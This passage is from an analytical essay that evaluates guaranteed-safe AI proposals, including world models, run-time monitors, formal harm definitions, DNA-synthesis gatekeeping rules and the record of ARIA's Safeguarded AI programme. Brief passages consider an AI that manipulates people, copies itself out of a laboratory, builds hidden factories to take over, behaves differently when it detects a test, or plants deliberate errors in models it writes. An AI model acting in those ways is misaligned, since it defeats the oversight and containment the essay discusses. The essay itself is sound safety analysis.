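In an exchange collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies* (davidad is Dalrymple's online name), Joe Collman worried that a system cautious enough to be safe would be paralysed. It might do nothing, or hold the world on whatever path seemed least harmful. Dalrymple agreed that doing nothing is the most likely way for the approach to fail, and suggested installing solar panels with robots as a valuable task that might avoid this. The robots would install the panels without hurting animals or permanently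 altering existing structures, and would speak to people only from a tightly structured script.

The same worry arises for Bengio's plan, in which the AI considers many rival models. A sceptic in the online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues asked how an AI that was conservative over a million models would ever do anything. Skalse replied that the models may agree on what matters. The chance that a building picked at random from anywhere on earth has a particular floor plan may be less than one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof.

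This is a good answer when safety depends on the door or the roof. But an AI planning an evacuation would need to know where the stairs were, and their location would differ across the million floor plans.

### How capable the model has to be

That sceptic's more basic objection was that a useful world model would have to be about as capable as the AI it checks. The example was an AI that writes software. A dangerous program might exploit a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the makers of the attacked software. If the world model can't tell such a program from a harmless one, the gatekeeper has to reject both, and nobody can run any code the AI writes. The sceptic argued that telling them apart probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. Conservatism doesn't help much, because most of the work is in building a model that predicts well at all.

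Skalse answered that the model only has to predict the variables that the specification mentions, and only for the outputs the AI might produce. The sceptic then doubted that a perfectly readable model as smart as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would be useful for anything. Skalse agreed that it would be of little use for proving safety, but for a different reason. A world model needs deep abilities in a narrow area, and GPT-3's are wide and shallow. A detailed model of the human body, for example, might establish whether a chemical is safe to swallow. The check would still work even if the AI developing the drug knew many things that this model leaves out.

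For software, later events have mostly supported Skalse's position. If the gatekeeper requires a proof with every program, the AI does the difficult reasoning, and the world model only has to describe accurately the processor and what an attacker can do. The 2026 proofs about Signal and 123 open-source libraries worked roughly this way, though they didn't cover other people's software that a program might contact.

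The sceptic's argument is stronger outside software, but it depends on whether the AI knows a route to harm that the model leaves out, not on how much the AI knows in total. An AI that could forecast the town's demand to the last litre would gain no way to flood the tank, because the model already allows for every demand in the range, but one that had worked out that the valve sticks could flood it easily. So the model can be far less capable than the AI, as long as it covers every route to harm that the AI might find, either by describing the route or by being vague enough to include it.

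Dalrymple and colleagues argue that it should be possible to build good world models for the most dangerous AI systems. In many of the worst scenarios, an AI carries out complicated plans very reliably. They reason that if the world is predictable enough for that, it is also predictable enough for people to model well.

The argument has a gap, because an AI might carry out a harmful plan using a few things it can predict well, while the verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI could choose. The AI's success would prove only that someone could model one route to harm, which is much easier than modeling all of them. The AI's own predictions may also be in a form that nobody can read or check.

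### Monitors and the time they buy

Ammann presents run-time monitors as an extra layer of defence. These monitors switch to the backup when sensor readings contradict the model. Dalrymple and colleagues include them in their sketch of a self-driving car, where they would ideally act before the assumptions fail.

In the example that opened this section, the monitor would detect that the level was 92 when the model allowed at most 90, but by then the tank would already have exceeded its limit. A monitor helps only if the system leaves enough margin to stay within its limits the first time the model is wrong.

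Suppose the engineers return to the original model, with demand between 2 and 6, but have the gatekeeper keep the level at 40 or above. If a main bursts and demand jumps to 12, the level after the first step is at least 34. The monitor raises the alarm and the backup takes over. With the valve fully open, the level then falls by at most 2 units per step, which gives people 12 steps to shut off the main. The guarantee under the wider model, with demand of up to 12, has to cover only those 12 steps.

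This can greatly improve the earlier bound. Suppose the world departs from the main model with probability 0.001 at each step, but the backup and its wider model fail in only one in a hundred of those cases. The chance of both failing at each step is then 0.00001, and the guarantee for 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 99%. But the one-in-a-hundred rate has to hold for the departures that actually happen, and it might not if, for example, a flood both bursts the water main and cuts off power to the valve.

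Monitors are also poor at detecting wrong probabilities. If the model gives a pump a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the readings look normal until the pump breaks, which takes 1,000 steps on average. If that first failure is the disaster, the monitor detects the error too late to prevent it. Making the monitor more sensitive also produces more false alarms. If it takes one reading per minute and gives a false alarm on one in 1,000, it interrupts the system more than once a day.

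Skalse would use a monitor in the chess example as well, and shut down the AI if the model's predictions ever proved wrong. This would work well for chess, where the worst result is a lost game. It would help much less with a pathogen or a published program, where the harm may be irreversible before the first error is visible, or with an AI that can alter the sensors.

### Whether every safety method has the same weakness

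Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the objection applies to any strategy for making AI safe, because every strategy rests on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. A world model, they argue, at least makes those beliefs explicit. They conclude that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

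Someone who trusts a chatbot because it passed its tests is assuming, perhaps without ever having written it down, that real users will resemble the testers. In a second thread on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, Skalse suggests that one could think of this kind of assumption as a very simple world model. Skalse expects building the more detailed models to be hard, but no harder than the problems facing other approaches, such as understanding the inner workings of trained networks.

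The conclusion goes too far, because people can have good evidence that something is safe without being able to model it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works. They relied on experience with patients, whose bodies included every relevant detail, known or not. A test on a real road likewise includes details that a modeller might miss and a proof would therefore omit, but it covers only the situations that happen to arise.

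So the reply is a fair defence against critics who would rely on testing alone, especially with an AI that might behave differently when it detects a test. Ammann says more modestly that it isn't clear that guaranteed-safe AI needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than its rivals, but neither version of the reply makes any particular world model more accurate.

### Checking models that machines learn or write

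For large systems, AI would learn the world model or help write it, and someone would then have to check the result. The obvious way to start is to count errors. If N independent tests find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/N. Showing that ε is at most 0.00001 therefore takes about 300,000 tests without an error. A flow meter that takes one reading per minute could supply these in about seven months, if successive readings were independent.

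The guarantee of 99% for a whole year needs an ε of about 0.00000002, which requires about 150 million tests. At one test per minute, that would take 285 years, so measurement alone can't support such a guarantee for a slow system. The engineers also need a reason why demand can't exceed 6, such as an outlet too narrow to let more through.

The tests also have to cover the conditions in which the AI will work. In Watson and colleagues' study of the taxiing aircraft, the risk in the dark was much higher than the pooled error rates suggested. Anyone who validated the pooled model on a similar mix of images would still have found it accurate.

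Dalrymple and colleagues suggest another test for a system that has learned to generate models, which is to check whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already proposed. Failing this test would show that the system is untrustworthy, but a system that passed might still be badly wrong about matters that science hasn't settled, and a capable AI is likely to act in those areas.

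Ammann wants AI to assist the modellers without replacing them. An assistant could, for instance, look for implications of the model that would surprise the human experts. Handing over the whole job would expose people to the assistant's mistakes, or to deliberate errors if the assistant had aims of its own. Limiting the AI's role seems wise given how selection works, because an AI that both writes the world model and proposes the plans has two chances to benefit from the same error.

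The best recent evidence for AI-written models comes from the Signal proof, but the processor it describes was unusually well documented and easy to test. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot is a better test of modelling physical things. According to Ammann, the robot learned entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball, but a simplified model with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players.

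Nobody has certified a bound on how far those springs can differ from real rubber. The robot doesn't need one, because a bad prediction only loses it a point and it can still win the match. A gatekeeper for a power station would need such a bound, and collecting the evidence for it would take many more shots, including the awkward ones a clever opponent would choose.

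## Can safety be specified for the uses that matter?

Even with a perfect world model, somebody has to decide which outcomes the gatekeeper should reject and express that decision mathematically. For the water tank this takes one line, because safety means keeping the level between 10 and 90. Dalrymple and colleagues expect many single-purpose systems to allow a definition of this kind, but think general-purpose assistants may need a broad definition of harm.

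Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI list some applications with checkable specifications and others without them. The code translator has to produce a program equivalent to the original, and programmers can define equivalence, at least in simple cases. The household robot has to move around people while "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and the medical agent has to offer "precise and effective treatment recommendations". Both goals are sensible, but no verifier could check either as written.

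### Why "harm" is hard to write down

Suppose a company wants to prove that its chatbot never gives harmful advice. Advice to stop taking a medicine may save one person and kill another, so the world model would have to cover the user's health and what the user does next. The company could instead forbid advice that the AI believes is harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. "Harm" is also vague, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether someone was harmed. Dickson finds the same difficulty with misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

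Another option is to infer what people want from what they do. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data can't settle what people want. Suppose an engineer has always kept the tank at 50. The engineer may want a level of 50, or may want to stay as far as possible from both limits, and past readings fit both explanations equally well. If a repair lowers the upper limit to 70, the engineer would keep the level at 50 under the first explanation but lower it to 40 under the second.

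Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules faces theoretical as well as practical limits. Young finds that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" (roughly, a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour) are NP-complete. As with network verification, this probably rules out a method that is fast in every case, but one can still check an easy condition like the tank's.

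### A causal definition of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless propose a definition of harm in an appendix. It uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that calculate each variable from its causes. To find out what would have happened otherwise, one sets a variable by hand and recalculates everything that depends on it. The definition also needs a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An action that led to an outcome o caused harm if

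- the utility of o is below the default, and
- some other action would have led to an outcome with a higher utility than o.

The default utility separates harming people from failing to help them. Suppose the tank is at 12 units, the town draws 6 and the AI lets nothing in. The level falls to 6 and the fire hydrants lose pressure. Suppose this outcome has a utility of 0.3, and the default is 0.9. The AI caused harm, because an inflow of 10 would have kept the supply normal, with a utility of 0.9. Now suppose the AI keeps the supply normal but could have raised the utility to 1 by also softening the water. It caused no harm, because 0.9 is not below the default.

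If a specification compares an AI's behaviour with a default, someone has to choose that default, and the choice can determine whether the AI counts as safe. Ammann's revised plan for the British programme mentions one possibility, a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. If an AI controls the only valve that fills a town's water tank, and doing nothing means leaving it shut, the tank soon runs dry, so almost any policy looks good by comparison.

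A single utility for the whole outcome can also hide who gets hurt. Suppose a drought forces the AI to cut off one of two districts. Cutting off the west has a utility of 0.4, because the hospital is there, and cutting off the east has 0.5. By the definition, cutting off the east causes no harm, since the only alternative was worse, though people in the east might well disagree. If we applied the definition to each person separately, either choice would cause harm, and a rule against causing harm would forbid both.

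Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge". The definition also requires a better world model than the tank's simple rule does, because the model has to correctly predict what would have happened if the AI had acted differently.

### Forbidden states

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests avoiding a general definition of harm. For each application, the designers specify which states are forbidden and, separately, what goal the system should reach. The verifier then has to show that the system reaches the goal without entering a forbidden state, as in Neustroev and colleagues' pendulum task.

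Another advantage of such a specification is that an AI can satisfy it completely. Dalrymple and colleagues require this of all their specifications, so that the AI has no reason to keep pushing for a higher score. Keeping the tank between 10 and 90 meets this requirement, but making the town as happy as possible does not, because the AI would never be finished.

But a list of forbidden states covers only the harms its writers thought of. If the AI could also choose between a clean reservoir and a polluted river, the tank's specification would allow it to choose the river. The engineers could add a rule about water quality, and Ammann would use narrow AI systems to look for such gaps. However, nobody could prove the list was complete, because the proof would need the general definition of harm that the list was meant to replace.

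Ammann replies that most approaches to AI safety have a similar gap between what people intend and what they specify, and that outsiders can at least inspect a formal specification. In Constitutional AI, developers train a model on written principles, and it isn't entirely clear how those principles affect its behaviour. This is a good argument for formal rules. But a trained model might refuse to pump river water even if nobody had written a rule about it, and formal rules can't cover a case that nobody wrote down, so it makes sense to use both.

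People also disagree about what to forbid. The fire brigade might want the tank never to fall below 40, while residents might prefer lower pumping costs. Definition 3.1 leaves such questions to collective deliberation where possible. Ammann's revised plan includes research on how to conduct that deliberation, such as bargaining methods for groups with different attitudes to risk.

### Four rules for a DNA synthesiser

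A DNA synthesiser builds DNA molecules to match a sequence of letters that a customer supplies. An AI that had designed a dangerous virus could try to order the virus's DNA this way. Participants in the debate have proposed or attacked at least four rules for preventing this, and each needs a very different world model.

| Rule | What the world model has to cover | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
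| Make only sequences that are harmless to humans | Human biology and what people might do with the product | Nobody can build the model |
| Make only sequences on an approved list | The machine and its software | Blocks almost everything new |
| Never make the pathogens on a banned list | The machine and its software | Misses new pathogens |
| Make no virus whose proteins could help it enter a human cell | How viral proteins interact with proteins on the surface of human cells | Blocks some useful products and misses other kinds of harm |

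Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds rightly consider the first rule hopeless. Hatfield-Dodds points out in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. A commenter on Dickson's essay adds that the proof would have to cover every indirect way the DNA could threaten human biology.

Omohundro's version uses the approved list, and proving that the machine obeys it involves no biology. The experts who write the list still have to judge each sequence, but they can rely on experience with sequences that people already use. But there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of just 100 letters, so any list would leave out nearly all of them, including nearly every new sequence an AI might design to treat a disease.

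Even the list of banned genomes, one of Dalrymple and colleagues' easy early tasks, has to cover near matches, and a wholly new pathogen could still get through. A genome of 30,000 letters, about the length of the Covid-19 virus's, has 90,000 variants that differ from it by a single letter.

Ammann's rule would catch some new pathogens. The verifier would pair each protein that a virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model the two within a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If the virus has 30 proteins and the cells have 3,000 kinds on their surface, that makes 90,000 calculations, each far smaller than a simulation of a human body. To avoid blocking too many useful products, Ammann would stockpile antibodies against the dangerous proteins and block only the sequences that no antibody could counter. Ammann admits this is beyond current capabilities.

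Even if the rule worked, it would not establish that a sequence is harmless. Checking proteins in pairs could miss a virus that needs two of its own proteins at once to enter a cell. A virus that destroys wheat would pass. So would one of Dickson's examples, a sequence that someone inserts into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

Ammann's check also falls short of what Dalrymple and colleagues specify for their "bioengineering agent". The agent has to reject dangerous sequences and identify and accept those that could improve people's health. A cautious check can reject the dangerous sequences by rejecting too much, but it then fails to accept the beneficial ones.

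### What Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023

In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro describe how provably safe infrastructure could stop terrorists at every stage of using AI to design and release a virus. AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". The paper does not mention an approved list.

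Hatfield-Dodds slightly misread this proposal, in which "safe for humans" describes the design AI, not the synthesis machines. His objection still applies to the paper because the design AI would need the kind of proof he considers out of reach. Omohundro's approved list fits the paper's general scheme, in which secure hardware can establish safety by checking a cryptographic signature, because a board could sign the sequences it had approved. But the list is a later explanation that covers only the synthesis machines.

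Dickson criticizes the ambitious version of both papers' proposals. He discusses the bioengineering agent from the 2024 paper and a machine, based on the 2023 paper, with a proof that it can't produce harmful DNA. He assumes that such a proof would involve years of simulated infections. Neither critic's argument about biology applies to a machine that only compares orders with a list.

### Are the feasible uses the important ones?

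Retreating to such narrow rules invites Hatfield-Dodds's objection about scope, that advocates cite closed domains to show feasibility and advanced AI to show importance.

The advocates have given him good reason to complain. Dalrymple and colleagues say they are proposing strategies for solving the AI safety problem "in general", and the subtitle of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper is "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a computer has only finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This argument assumes that somebody has already stated the safety property formally. Nobody has done that for harmful advice from a chatbot, so the argument offers no way to control it.

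Ammann makes the narrower claim that the approach is meant for AI that people can't safely deal with directly, perhaps because it could manipulate them, copy itself out of the laboratory or improve itself. The aim is to contain such an AI and still get useful work out of it in areas such as electricity grids and supply chains. The approach is not meant for AI that can discover and exploit new physics by computation alone.

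Besides chatbots, Ammann leaves out problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Large groups can be easier to model. Nobody can predict whether a particular household will run a bath at eight o'clock, but the number of baths run at that time across 10,000 households may be much the same on most ordinary mornings.

Ammann expects the approach to matter most for securing infrastructure. Verified software and hardware could protect power, water and transport from attacks by people or AI. Each application would be narrow, but the same workflow could produce many of them.

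This answer makes the approach more feasible by shifting much of its benefit from making the AI itself safe to protecting the things an AI might attack. In the comments on Ammann's essay, a participant who appears to be Hatfield-Dodds welcomes better software security but doesn't consider it an AI safety agenda, though it could be part of one. Another participant replies that software security and AI safety are inseparable, because someone could steal a well-behaved AI from its developers and use it against them.

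A commenter on Dickson's essay raised a harder problem for the infrastructure plan. An AI trying to take over could build its own factories underground or in space, without touching anything people had secured. Omohundro agreed that this problem is "potentially huge". His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the greatest danger will come before that infrastructure exists.

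The scope objection therefore succeeds against the claim that guaranteed-safe AI solves AI safety in general, but not against Ammann's narrower claim. A water system that an AI can't break into is worth having even if chatbots remain unverified. How much such protection reduces the overall danger depends on how many routes to disaster go through systems that people can specify.

### Competition from unrestricted systems

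Hatfield-Dodds also argues that restricted systems will lose to unrestricted ones. He doesn't expect explicit software to match machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is strongest. He also thinks relying on tool AI, which answers questions but doesn't act, is unstable, because a user could write a simple loop that asks the tool for a robot's best next action, has the robot carry it out, and repeats.

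Tegmark and Omohundro expect verified code to perform as well as the networks it replaces, but extracting such code has so far worked only on a small scale. They also argue that checking proofs would take little computation, since a computer could store a record of the programs it had already checked.

Omohundro gives a better reply in the comments on Ammann's essay. He argues that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a gatekeeper can check solutions from any kind of network. This largely answers the objection for problems that people can state formally. But a company that wants an AI to write a persuasive advertisement or be a patient tutor has no formal statement to give the gatekeeper, and may buy an unrestricted system instead.

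A gatekeeper also doesn't help if a competitor leaves it out. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore require the makers of powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only code with a proof of compliance. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning AGI without quantitative safety bounds, as American law bans the sale of drugs without them. Omohundro acknowledges that although governments could regulate AI that needs a trillion-dollar data centre, small models that run on phones may also become capable of serious harm.

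ARIA originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. By May 2026, Ammann had revised the plan and considered timely international agreement on this less likely. This supports the worry that some developers won't accept the restriction, though it doesn't show that restricted systems perform worse.

### Matching the proof to the machine

Dickson's fifth challenge would remain even with a valid proof. Suppose a laboratory buys a DNA synthesiser with a proof that machines of this design can't make smallpox. The laboratory still has to check whether its own machine matches the design. The machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a thorough inspection would require taking it apart and comparing it with detailed plans. Dickson argues that such inspections would have to be continuous, that AI companies would be unlikely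 to allow them, and that they would create security risks.

Dalrymple and colleagues claim that proofs would let parties who distrust each other cooperate, and compare this to nuclear treaties, under which each side can verify what the other is doing. The comparison partly supports Dickson, because those treaties rely heavily on physical inspections. But it also suggests that agreements are possible even when they require inspections.

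Ammann would use cryptography to tie certificates to systems, but acknowledges that people also need to trust the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys, so that a machine someone had opened could no longer identify itself as the approved one. This wouldn't help if the fault was there from the start. They cite an attack in which a hidden component on a chip slowly charges until it opens a back door. They would protect the manufacturing process and design hardware that is easier to inspect, but they list both as research still to do.

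The problem is smaller for software, because anyone can compare two files byte by byte. Tom's Hardware reports that Google DeepMind chose to verify Signal's compiled code, which a processor runs, instead of the source code that programmers write. A compilation error therefore can't make the proof irrelevant. However, the proof covers only a test program, not the app on people's phones. Ammann's revised plan lists matching proofs to systems as an open challenge.

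### The record of ARIA's programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was set up to test much of this in practice. *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“*, an article in the German magazine t3n, reported when Bengio joined as scientific director in 2024 that the programme had a budget of £59 million over four years. It planned to build a "gatekeeper AI" that would check other AI systems in areas such as transport and energy. The article noted that such gatekeepers were still purely hypothetical.

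The programme had three parts, covering tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) announced two of the nine application projects. One would use PRISM, the program that Păsăreanu and colleagues used for the taxiing aircraft, to calculate guarantees for AI that manages business processes.

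The other project, SAGEflex, concerns the British electricity grid, which will have to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Many small AI controllers could learn to do this together, but grid operators haven't adopted them because the controllers lack safety guarantees. The team planned to write safety specifications, test problems and software for comparing solutions. Ammann considers electricity grids a good fit for the approach, yet in 2025 researchers still had to work out what the specifications should be.

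In November 2025, ARIA dropped the second phase of the machine-learning part, shortly before applications were due to close. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought AI companies would soon develop most of the abilities the programme needed. He had already told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer then raised the possibility of stopping the selection at once, and the chief executive agreed.

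Dalrymple planned to broaden the programme's tools instead. His leading idea for demonstrating them was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send data that once went through dedicated wires. He chose this kind of application partly because AI might change society sooner than expected, and partly because information technology gives faster feedback than other fields.

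Ammann, the new director and formerly the programme's technical specialist, has revised the plan to start with cybersecurity and move on to physical systems, such as energy networks and medical devices, as the tools improve. The programme is due to end in late 2027. By May 2026 it had committed all its money for tools but still had some left for applications.

Neither Oxford's announcement nor Ammann's revised plan reports a measured result from a funded project. The plan describes what the teams hope to build and says success would mean "credible proof points" before the programme ends.

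Hatfield-Dodds called the whole guaranteed-safe AI approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair less than a year after the 2024 paper, and said the ARIA projects would test the approach. Two years into the programme, ARIA's plan still contained no result that would answer Hatfield-Dodds.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic produced the large software proofs of 2026 outside ARIA's programme, which supports Dalrymple's prediction that AI companies would develop the ability to write proofs without ARIA's help. DeepMind researcher Swarat Chaudhuri says in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* that there is still "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software.

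ARIA dropped the machine-learning phase because it expected others to provide the AI, so the decision is not evidence against world models or specifications. The revised plan still funds a common language for writing both, and better ways for people to audit them. ARIA predicts that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to check those with particular care.

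The turn to cybersecurity is harder to interpret. Neither director says that physical world models had proved too difficult. But world models and specifications are probably easiest to write for software, so success there would be weak evidence that the approach can work for a hospital or an economy.

For climate science, epidemiology and economics, the revised plan is less ambitious than the 2024 paper and includes nothing comparable to Dalrymple and colleagues' climate agent. It aims to make scientific models easier to audit, not to certify an AI that acts on them. It also suggests that verifiers may have to check these models for consistency instead of correctness.
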